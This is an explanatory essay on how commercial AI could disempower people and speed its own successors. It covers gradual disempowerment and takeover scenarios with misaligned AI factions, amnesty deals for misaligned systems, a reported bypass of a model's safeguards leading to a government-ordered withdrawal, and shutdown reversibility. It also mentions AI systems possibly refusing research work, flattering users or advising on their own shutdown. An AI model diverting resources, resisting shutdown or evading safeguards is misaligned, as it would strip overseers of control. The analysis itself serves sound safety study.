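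States depend on workers for tax revenue, and even a dictator needs police who will obey. Governments funded by oil instead of taxes tend to answer less to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect revenue from AI companies to have a similar effect. If police and soldiers were automated, there would also be no officers or troops who could refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas that badly harm the people who hold them have tended to die out along with the communities that adopted them, but AI systems could keep such ideas in circulation without human believers. The paper's small early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 and did little damage. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and a few lines of prompting could then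 lead later models from other developers to behave similarly.

Disempowerment can be relative, where people remain well off but control a shrinking share of what happens, or absolute, where they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while the share that people direct falls from all of it to 2 per cent. People would then have twice as much to spend as before but almost no say in how the economy develops. Absolute disempowerment could follow if AI companies outbid people for land and energy.

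Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to give everyone an income would move the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens would live on payments from a government that no longer needed their taxes, so leverage would shift from citizens to the government. Meanwhile, the companies could spend part of their profits on influencing the government.

The oil comparison supports a narrower conclusion than the paper draws from it. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one since. Democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work but vote in large numbers. So institutions can keep serving people they don't need economically, at least if the institutions were sound to begin with and other citizens are still working. There is no precedent for a society in which almost no one's work is needed.

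### Would the owners lose power too?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes, bases its main objection on the point that people who lose their wages may still own shares. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do, their wages should fall to about the cost of running them, as in Bostrom's economy of digital minds, and governments could tax anything above that. Most people might end up with very little, while a small group of owners and officials would hold more power than anyone does now. The notes treat this concentration of power as a serious risk, but a different one from all of humanity losing control.

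The critic also asks how the people at the top would lose power. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments that matter most. If developers could reliably make AI systems do what they intended, these people would have truthful advisers to warn them and would be few enough to strike a deal. The notes include a guess that everyone being disempowered in that case is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend. The critic adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, which millions of AI researchers could use to correct the systems' remaining faults.

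David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, answers the point about ownership with history. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he observed that English aristocrats owned the land and had political connections, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Kings began with absolute power and ended as figureheads. The aristocrats are an imperfect parallel because they lost out to other humans who owned the factories, whereas today's investors can buy shares in AI companies. The kings are a closer parallel because they kept their titles while ministers made the decisions, and an owner who cannot follow what AI managers are doing could end up in the same position.

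In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a co-author also responds to the hope that leaders would strike a deal. If several small states in an arms race each had a loyal AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might rush to make binding threats before their rivals did. The co-author is unsure which would happen, and says it depends on whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone becomes more intelligent.

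The critic builds the strongest case for the opposing view and finds it more convincing than expected. In it, about twenty companies sell AI that is not quite loyal, though it is not trying to seize power. Anyone who wants to compete must use systems that divert more than 99 per cent of the resources they handle to worthless projects of their own. Users prefer flattering assistants to truthful ones, and a popular ideology develops to justify the arrangement. The critic still considers this scenario unlikely, partly because buyers need truthful answers on anything they can check, and systems that are truthful there might also be truthful about things buyers can't check.

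Both sides of the dispute expect most people to lose bargaining power in the commercial stage if AI replaces their work. They disagree about whether any humans could still use the remaining power, which depends on how faithfully AI systems serve their owners.

There is also disagreement about how much control people have now. Commenting on *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025), David Manheim objected that disempowerment implies losing some control that people currently have, and that nobody has defined that control. A majority of citizens who wanted a company to turn off a data centre could not reliably make it do so today. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2026 essay, similarly questions whether existing institutions are aligned well enough with people for their corrective mechanisms to work. If they are not, people have less to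 lose than the disempowerment argument assumes, but also fewer ways to prevent the loss. The essay cites a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo, who describes a cycle in which institutions delegate to AI because humans are inefficient, human skills then decay, and resistance becomes harder.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues on sociological grounds that gradual scenarios contain too little conflict. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that they include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process down, as though societies would slide towards catastrophe without organised opposition. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, much as a rumour can start a run on a healthy bank. Fear of AI could therefore produce a political upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before AI was capable enough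 to cause one directly.

This criticism is fair for any account in which people simply watch, but less fair for *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper does address why people would not notice and organise, arguing that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect a fight, but a fight can also make things worse, for example if a government takes emergency powers over AI and keeps them.

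### Factions, bargains and the Native American comparison

Scott Alexander considered a different possibility in "Tales of Takeover in CCF-World" (2023), in which AI systems have goals of their own but none is strong enough to take over alone. CCF is the compute-centric framework, researcher Tom Davidson's forecast of a continuous but fast takeoff. Alexander talked to people involved in that work and to Kokotajlo, who was then at OpenAI. In these stories, people hand much of the economy to millions of AI assistants, some of them with slightly wrong goals, and the events take perhaps three or four years.

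Kokotajlo expected each company's AIs to form a faction. Perhaps three to ten companies could train the largest models, and all copies of a model would have similar values because they came from the same training run. Each faction might behave like an insect colony, with no internal disagreements and so no need for elections or minority rights, and it would deal with other factions by treaty. If companies gave the copies different values for different jobs, the factions would be smaller and humans would have more possible allies. Kokotajlo thought deliberately encouraging such variety might help a little, but only if a long series of assumptions held.

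Vaid's cheating experiments only partly support this idea. Behaviour differed between models, but copies of the same model also behaved differently depending on what they had seen their teammates do. Similar training does not guarantee that copies will stay alike once they have different jobs and information.

Alexander also describes a bargain in which a government or company offers amnesty to any misaligned system that turns itself in. A system that wanted paperclips, for instance, might receive a million of them. Researchers could then recall its copies, find out where the training had gone wrong and warn everyone else. A system that expected to conquer the world would refuse, but one whose best prospect was to serve under close supervision might accept. Kokotajlo worried mainly that humans would break the deal, since AI systems cannot sue and a frightened public might not tolerate a confessed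 misaligned system running in a data centre. He wanted someone important to set up a framework in advance to make the promise credible.

In the best of the bad outcomes, the AI systems have so many different goals that they find it useful to keep property, courts and some kind of shared government. Humans end up like Native Americans in the modern United States, poorer and with little influence but protected by the same laws as everyone else. Kokotajlo put the chance of something like this working at about 5 per cent.

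Alexander gives three reasons why Native Americans kept some land and rights after their defeat, and asks whether each would protect humans. First, some of the victors had moral objections to taking everything, but a misaligned AI system might have none. Second, the last resources were not worth fighting for. Humans would have the same protection at first, but it would weaken as AI systems took over the economy and perhaps the military. Third, other minorities have a reason to defend Native rights, because a government that abolished those rights could abolish theirs next. AI factions might not have this reason to defend humans, since humans would be so obviously different that excluding them would set no precedent.

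He also uses the comparison to explain why people might not stop. Native leaders understood the danger from Europeans, yet a leader losing a civil war would offer the British a foothold in return for help, and the other side then had to turn to the French. The United States and China could adopt AI in the same way, each putting off the question of whether it was safe.

The comparison with Native nations and Europeans understates human power during the commercial stage. Humans choose how to train AI systems, control the computers those systems run on and can delete them, while Native nations had no similar control over Europeans. Epidemics also killed much of the Native population, and nothing equivalent happens in these scenarios. After a superintelligence arrives, the comparison may overstate human power. Europeans needed Native trade, knowledge and military help for generations, and their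 minds worked in the same way as those of the people they fought. A superintelligence might need nothing from humans, and its mind might work differently from theirs.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly a state can take a commercial AI system away. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted organisations for defending computer networks. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*,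 the company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities in the company's own tests. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more requests that are harmless. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable was available to users worldwide again the next day.

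Anthropic had to accept conditions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that it had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. DW reports that he reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions.

The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in specified countries, although its order covered nearly all foreigners. The department also treated access to a model as an export, even though users receive only the model's answers. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the authority plausible but the facts unclear.

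None of this delayed the shutdown. Anthropic disagreed in public and obeyed the same evening. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that investors had recently valued the company at $965 billion and that it had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, so it had a great deal to lose from a fight. The government had already used its position as a customer against the company. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contract terms, and in March the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk". At this level of dependence, a large market share gave a developer little protection against a determined state.

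The government has since extended its influence over releases without publishing the rules. Executive Order 14409, signed ten days before the shutdown, called for a framework under which developers would give the government access to new models for up to thirty days before release. The order disclaims mandatory licensing, which Just Security argues would need a statute. But RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, at first limited its GPT-5.6 models to approved organisations and said this should not become the long-term default. That restricted release lasted two weeks. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) suggests that developers comply because resisting would probably hurt them more.

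The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes it as voluntary in name only. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered. This looks more like the critic's prediction of concentrated power than a general loss of human control. People can still switch off the most advanced AI, but only a few officials and executives can do so, and they work under rules that the public cannot read.

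### Shutting down a system that people depend on

The June order was an easy test of reversibility. Fable had been available for three days, so hardly anyone could have reorganised a business around it. Anthropic's older models stayed online, and customers could turn to its competitors. Withdrawing every capable model after hospitals and banks had relied on them for five years would be much harder, even if the government had the same legal powers.

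The more a society depends on an AI system, the stronger the evidence officials need to justify shutting it down. Suppose, using invented figures, that a system might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion and that a shutdown would prevent it. If the shutdown costs $1 billion, it is worthwhile on average when the chance of disaster is above 0.1 per cent. If society has come to depend on the system and the shutdown costs $200 billion, the chance has to be above 20 per cent. Officials may not get evidence that strong until the harm has begun. A society could therefore pass the point where a shutdown is practical while its government still has the legal right to order one.

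The government may also come to depend on the systems it regulates. In June, officials could assess the danger and write their letter without Fable. A later government might use AI to judge threats, run its networks and predict the effects of a shutdown, and some of that advice might come from the system under suspicion. The events of June also tested only whether a company would obey, not whether an AI system would resist, because the models played no part in the decision.

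Whether a system can be withdrawn also depends on who holds copies of it. Anthropic controlled access to both models, so one letter was enough to withdraw them. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once the weights are published, though governments can still act at certain chokepoints. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, doubt that the United States can stop advanced AI from spreading by controlling exports. Kimi could find the same software flaws, which suggests that withdrawing Fable removed little of the capability that had alarmed officials.

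A bipartisan bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require off switches by law. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes the bill. A working switch would help against a system that had locked out its operators, but it would not make a shutdown less expensive. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, criticises the lack of proportionate remedies. Partial measures, such as limiting a system to low-risk tasks while investigators examine it, would be especially useful when a full shutdown was too expensive.

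Companies can also make a shutdown less disruptive by maintaining older systems, using several suppliers and having staff practise working without AI. A hospital that ran one ward by hand for a week each year would know whether it could still do so. But practice and spare staff cost money every year, so a hospital that gave them up could charge less than one that kept them.

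## How commercial AI speeds up the making of its successor

Commercial AI speeds up the development of its successor by funding it and by doing some of the research. When a hospital pays an AI developer for advice on beds and drugs, the developer spends part of the fee on chips and researchers. Those researchers use the company's existing models to write code and run experiments, so a better model helps them build the next one sooner. Funding can take years to have an effect because it depends on contracts and chip factories. Software research can move much faster, so accounts of an intelligence explosion concentrate on it.

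### How revenue becomes computing power

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) split the growth of AI's resources into three factors. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing as the year before, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. Together these factors multiply effective compute, the amount of computing adjusted for how well software uses it, by about 11 a year. Genewein and colleagues round this down to 10 and warn that each factor is uncertain.

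Effective compute grows through higher spending, better software and cheaper hardware, and revenue mainly funds the spending. Measured on a logarithmic scale because the three factors multiply, spending accounts for about 38 per cent of the growth, software 45 per cent and hardware 17 per cent. If spending stopped rising, effective compute would still grow about 4.5-fold a year. A collapse in commercial demand would therefore slow the successor's development but not stop it, as long as companies could still pay their researchers.

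There has been no sign of a collapse. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd (2026) added up the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate when he wrote in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share rose.

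Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's report on the company's securities filing of 2 November 2026. Revenue rose 47 per cent over the previous quarter, which would compound to about 4.7-fold over a year, well below Anthropic's earlier trend. The company went from an operating profit to an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

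Anthropic's filing lists about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so the company is counting on sales it has not yet made. The total does not separate chips used to serve customers from chips used for research. These commitments also don't guarantee that suppliers will build the data centres on time, or that a company with more computing will make discoveries faster.

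### Chips for customers or chips for research

A chip cannot answer a customer's question and train a new model at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company rents 100,000 chips for a year, and that each chip serving customers earns enough to rent 2.5 chips the next year. If the company always uses 60 per cent of its chips to serve customers, it has 40,000 for research in the first year, 60,000 in the second and 90,000 in the third. If it splits them evenly, it has 50,000, then 62,500, then about 78,000. Over three years the two plans provide about the same amount of research, and from the fourth year the plan that favours customers has provided more in total.

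The best split of chips between research and customers therefore depends on how long the company thinks it has. If it expects a rival to build superintelligence within two years, it has a reason to turn customers away and put its chips into research, but if it expects the race to last five years, it should serve customers first. Fear of a fast takeoff could shorten the commercial stage, because companies that expected one would sell their best systems less widely. Investors ease the trade-off by lending against future revenue, which is what Anthropic's commitments amount to, but the supply of chips this year is still limited to what factories make.

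Greater efficiency also frees chips. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Customers may respond by asking for more, especially in fields like cyber-defence where attackers also have the newest models. Genewein and colleagues also say that developers may spend much of the new capacity on AI research, which would slow the fall in the price of commercial services.

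Although chips cannot serve customers and run research at the same time, some of the work done for customers may also help research directly. AI systems produce software tools, proofs, simulations and written reasoning as they work, and developers can use such material to train the next generation.

### Models that customers never see

AI companies usually use their most capable systems internally before releasing them. In 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR learned of three recent models that Anthropic had not released. Their training had ended in July, between August and September, and between September and October.

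Anthropic's staff were already working with these models. Those who used the most capable one estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had estimated about 6 times. The estimates came from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken them another way.

A company may hold a model back because it has not finished testing it, because the model costs too much to serve to millions of people, or because the government wants to examine it. So the AI system a bank relies on is often a generation or more behind the one helping to build its successor, and the bank's system contributes mostly money. Anyone who follows only public releases will also see progress late. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the estimated speed-up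 rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when METR added the unreleased models to its data. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the feedback behind an intelligence explosion.

### How much of the research AI systems do

OpenAI has published the most detailed account of using AI to develop AI. In September it announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks while people direct it and set the priorities. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher several days, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

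OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of assignments that would take a person two to four hours, without human help, up from 23 per cent in March. For assignments of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents completed 79 per cent of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

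The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September. Each researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays a day, 11 times as much as in May, Infobae reported in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

Most of the ideas still came from people. Researchers who worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One said that one of his ideas worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring credited people with all the main ideas for both models.

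OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so part of the rise in completed work may not reflect better models. If people learn which tasks suit agents, the success rate rises even when the agents stay the same. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) also cautions that more experiments and more code don't establish that science is moving faster. A completed task can still contain mistakes that take a person hours to correct.

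METR tried to compare what people and AI systems spend for the same research gain. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that they spent about 16 hours, or $2,500 worth of labour, on each further 1 per cent reduction, much of it on ideas that failed. Six AI models then tried to improve an already fast version, with up to $10,000 each. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent, while two older models made no real improvement. People would have needed roughly $2,500 to $3,750 for the same gains. The estimate for people is very uncertain, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since the test.

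Agents do worse when nobody can define success in advance. Researchers at Princeton and the UK's AI Security Institute took the main questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes agents that proposed impressive directions, dropped them because of poor or invented data, and left more than half their budgets unspent. Two papers are a very small sample, and these reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But OpenAI's staff also complain of the fault the reviewers found, weak judgement about what to pursue.

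### A growth equation for software

Whether this help leads to an explosion depends on the contest Bostrom described between design effort and recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement. Economists who study innovation use an equation that separates the two:

g = k R^λ A^(−β)

Here *A* is the level of AI software, measured by how much work a given set of chips can do with it, and *g* is the rate at which *A* grows. *R* is research effort, and *k* is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra effort raises the pace. If λ were 1, doubling the effort would double the pace. At 0.5, which is Hanson's square-root rule, doubling the effort would raise the pace by only 41 per cent, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for results. The exponent β (beta) determines how much harder progress becomes as software improves. If β is 0.5, each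 doubling of *A* makes the same effort about 29 per cent less productive.

While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Suppose instead that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. When *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* doubles too. The extra effort multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ, and the harder problems divide it by 2^β. Progress therefore speeds up if λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1, even though AI systems do all the research.

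Suppose that β is 0.5 and that software takes six months to double the first time. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it. Ten doublings, which make the software 1,024 times better, then take the following times:

| λ | λ/β | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.7 | 15 months | about 100 months |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 3 months | about 45 months |
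| 1 | 2 | 8 days | about 20 months |

In the middle row, progress accelerates throughout, but the ten doublings still take almost four years. This would be an intelligence explosion by definition, though firms and governments would have time to react, depending on the diffusion lag. In the bottom row, half of the ten doublings happen in roughly the last three months. Extended further, the equation gives infinitely many doublings by about month 20.5. That is impossible, so some limit that the equation omits must slow progress before then.

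The equation also represents software as a single number. A thousandfold gain in efficiency might produce a superintelligence, or just copies of a system that run on very little compute but still make poor choices about what to research.

### Why the ratio is hard to measure

Researchers cannot observe λ and β directly, but they can estimate how fast software and research effort have grown. If both have grown at steady rates for many years, the two effects must have cancelled out, and λ/β equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort.

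The ratio depends heavily on what counts as research effort, and reasonable estimates for the same decade put it on either side of 1. One estimate is that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If research effort has doubled each year, the ratio is about 1.6, and full automation would accelerate progress. But if effort means the computing that researchers use, and this has grown fourfold a year like the largest training runs, the ratio is about 0.8, and progress would slow. Genewein and colleagues also cite a higher estimate for algorithms, sixfold a year, which would raise the second ratio to about 1.3.

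Even a good estimate would describe human researchers, so it might not apply to AI. A million copies of one AI model might duplicate each other's ideas more than a million different people would, which would lower λ. But they might share results instantly and waste less effort, which would raise it. β could also increase as software approaches the limit a given chip imposes.

The need for experiments also limits the speedup. Researchers have to test new ideas for training models, and the tests need chips. Suppose that effort depends equally on thinking and experiments, so that *R* is the square root of their product. If the chips for experiments are fixed and AI improves only the thinking, doubling *A* raises *R* by only 41 per cent. This halves the effective value of λ. The middle row of the table would then have a ratio of 0.6, and its progress would slow down instead of speeding up. The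 bottom row would have a ratio of exactly 1, with a doubling every six months.

That may be too pessimistic, because better software lets the same chips run more experiments. This helps less if researchers can only learn what they need from models as large as the newest ones. The AI systems doing research would also compete for chips with their own experiments and with customers. The money loop then matters again, because revenue is one of the few ways to get more chips.

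OpenAI surveyed 101 research staff, asking what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's people or 30 per cent of its computing, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Staff seemed more willing to give up colleagues than computing, which hints that computing is the scarcer resource, though the question was hypothetical.

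Any task that AI cannot do may also hold the rest back. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding only doubles the researcher's output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI, which is more than such a strict bottleneck would allow. In *Because 8 ≈ e²* (2026), METR's Thomas Kwa considered this report and argued that coding agents alone had probably more than doubled what individual researchers achieve, though he noted that others at METR disagree. The extra code may be worth less than the old if a team tests many more ideas but finds good ones no more often.

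### Has progress already accelerated?

METR's study of Anthropic is the closest look outsiders have had. Anthropic scores its models on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimated that these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and it attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. It also saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress within 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

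The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The benchmarks also contain mostly tasks with clear answers. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check the reasoning.

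Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts, saying the details would help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but thought it was hard to say exactly how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Anthropic's staff felt 12 times as productive, yet the company progressed about twice as fast. If effort had risen twelvefold, λ would be only about 0.28. This is too crude to count as an estimate, because the staff figure applies only to the newest model and may be exaggerated, and the research has become harder. But the gap does suggest that much of the pace of progress depends on something other than how fast people work.

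The effect on OpenAI's results is smaller. By its own version of the index, the company has gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 a year that Epoch AI calculated for the industry since late 2024. That is about 17 per cent faster, while its agents' working hours grew enormously. Many of those hours came too recently to have affected a finished model, so a larger effect could still appear. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also gives a reason for caution about benchmarks in general. One of its four measures, which gives models five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, and companies have not concentrated their recent training on that kind of work.

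A different measure appeared to show a much sharper change. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki released scores for how badly the company's models predict unseen text before any later training, with lower scores being better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fitted two straight lines to the scores of 13 of these models. The score fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

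Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. At the recent rate, a company could get from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months, compared with almost three years at the old rate.

But in a footnote, Pachocki attributes the faster fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in smaller part to automation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous writer gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human ideas at once. If so, the curve is better evidence for the money loop than for the research loop, and the steep part may not last. Pachocki does add that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

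The measure has faults. OpenAI tested its models on code from its own projects, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI, worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). The score barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more useful, mostly through later training that the score leaves out. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes the same point about reinforcement learning, the stage in which models practise tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his own company's curve alongside the criticism.

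### Forecasts of the whole process

Tom Davidson built the best-known early model that combines the two loops. In his 2023 compute-centric framework, he assumed that the effective compute used to train an AI system determines how many economic tasks it can do. In the model, as AI takes over more tasks, investors spend more on chips and researchers improve software and hardware faster, so the next training run is larger. Davidson's median estimate for the length of takeoff was about three years, measured from when AI could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive work, weighted by economic value, to when it could do all of it.

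The model was useful because it replaced arguments about whether takeoff would be sudden with arguments about particular quantities. It was weakest where it used training compute to estimate the share of the economy's tasks AI could do, a relationship no one had measured. Training has also changed since then. Genewein and colleagues write that the stages after pretraining have begun to use as much compute as pretraining, or more, so a forecast based on one big training run misses a growing part of how models improve.

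The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027, released its AI Futures Model at the end of 2025. In this model, AI systems first automate coding, then learn research taste, or judgement about which experiments are worth running, and finally drive an intelligence explosion. The first milestone, an "automated coder", is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli made a similar change. Both forecasts came before METR and OpenAI published their autumn measurements.

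The model has 33 adjustable quantities. Kwa, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), found that changing one of them could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. This quantity describes whether each doubling in the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person, is easier to achieve than the last. If every doubling takes four months, eight doublings take 32 months, but if each takes a tenth less time than the one before, they take about 23. It is hard to tell these two patterns apart with only a few years of data. Kwa's own model has only eight quantities, and he expected AI to do 99 per cent of AI research in about 2032.

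Evidence from late 2026 has supported both faster and slower forecasts. Mowshowitz considers the doubled pace at Anthropic several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline, and quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Anthropic's research could plausibly be almost fully automated at the end of 2027. The technologist Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasters have been far too optimistic. He found that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could finish 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 or extrapolations of METR's benchmark had implied.

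Both observations could be right. Anthropic's staff told METR that the speed-up comes mainly from AI assisting people, and that AI does little research alone. An assistant can double a team's pace without being able to complete a month-long project unsupervised. But in the growth equation, growth becomes explosive only if AI does all the research. Naam's evidence is therefore more relevant to when an explosion could begin, while METR's shows that companies can move much faster before then. How much faster also depends on whether the AI systems are willing to do the work, since they could have their own reasons to help or refuse.

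### Routes to superintelligence and what could slow them

These forecasts mostly follow one route to superintelligence, in which AI improves AI. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes, which could operate at the same time. They start from an AI that matches a human across most kinds of thinking, and define superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people.

The most familiar route to superintelligence is scale. Developers could train larger models on more data, or run millions of human-level systems at high speed. Even if no single copy were smarter than a person, it is hard to deny that such a workforce would be a superintelligence. But high-quality human text may run out later this decade, and training on model-generated data can make today's systems worse. Energy, chips and investment would all have to keep growing by many orders of magnitude. More computing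 power also brings less than proportional gains on problems where the number of possibilities grows very rapidly, because progress there comes from better search methods.

A new design could remove some of these obstacles, for example by learning from much less data, but forecasters can say little about when someone will find one. AI systems might find one sooner if they become good at generating and testing unusual ideas. The rejected papers in the Princeton experiment suggest that they still do this badly.

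Recursive improvement could involve more than AI systems redesigning their own software and chips. They can also leave behind knowledge that later systems use, much as people built up science over centuries without any change in their genes, and they can divide up work and specialise. Genewein and colleagues consider it possible that growth would become hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises as the total rises, as in the bottom row of the table, but they regard this as a strong assumption. Growth in finite systems usually slows and follows an S-shaped curve, and nobody knows at what point growth in AI research would slow.

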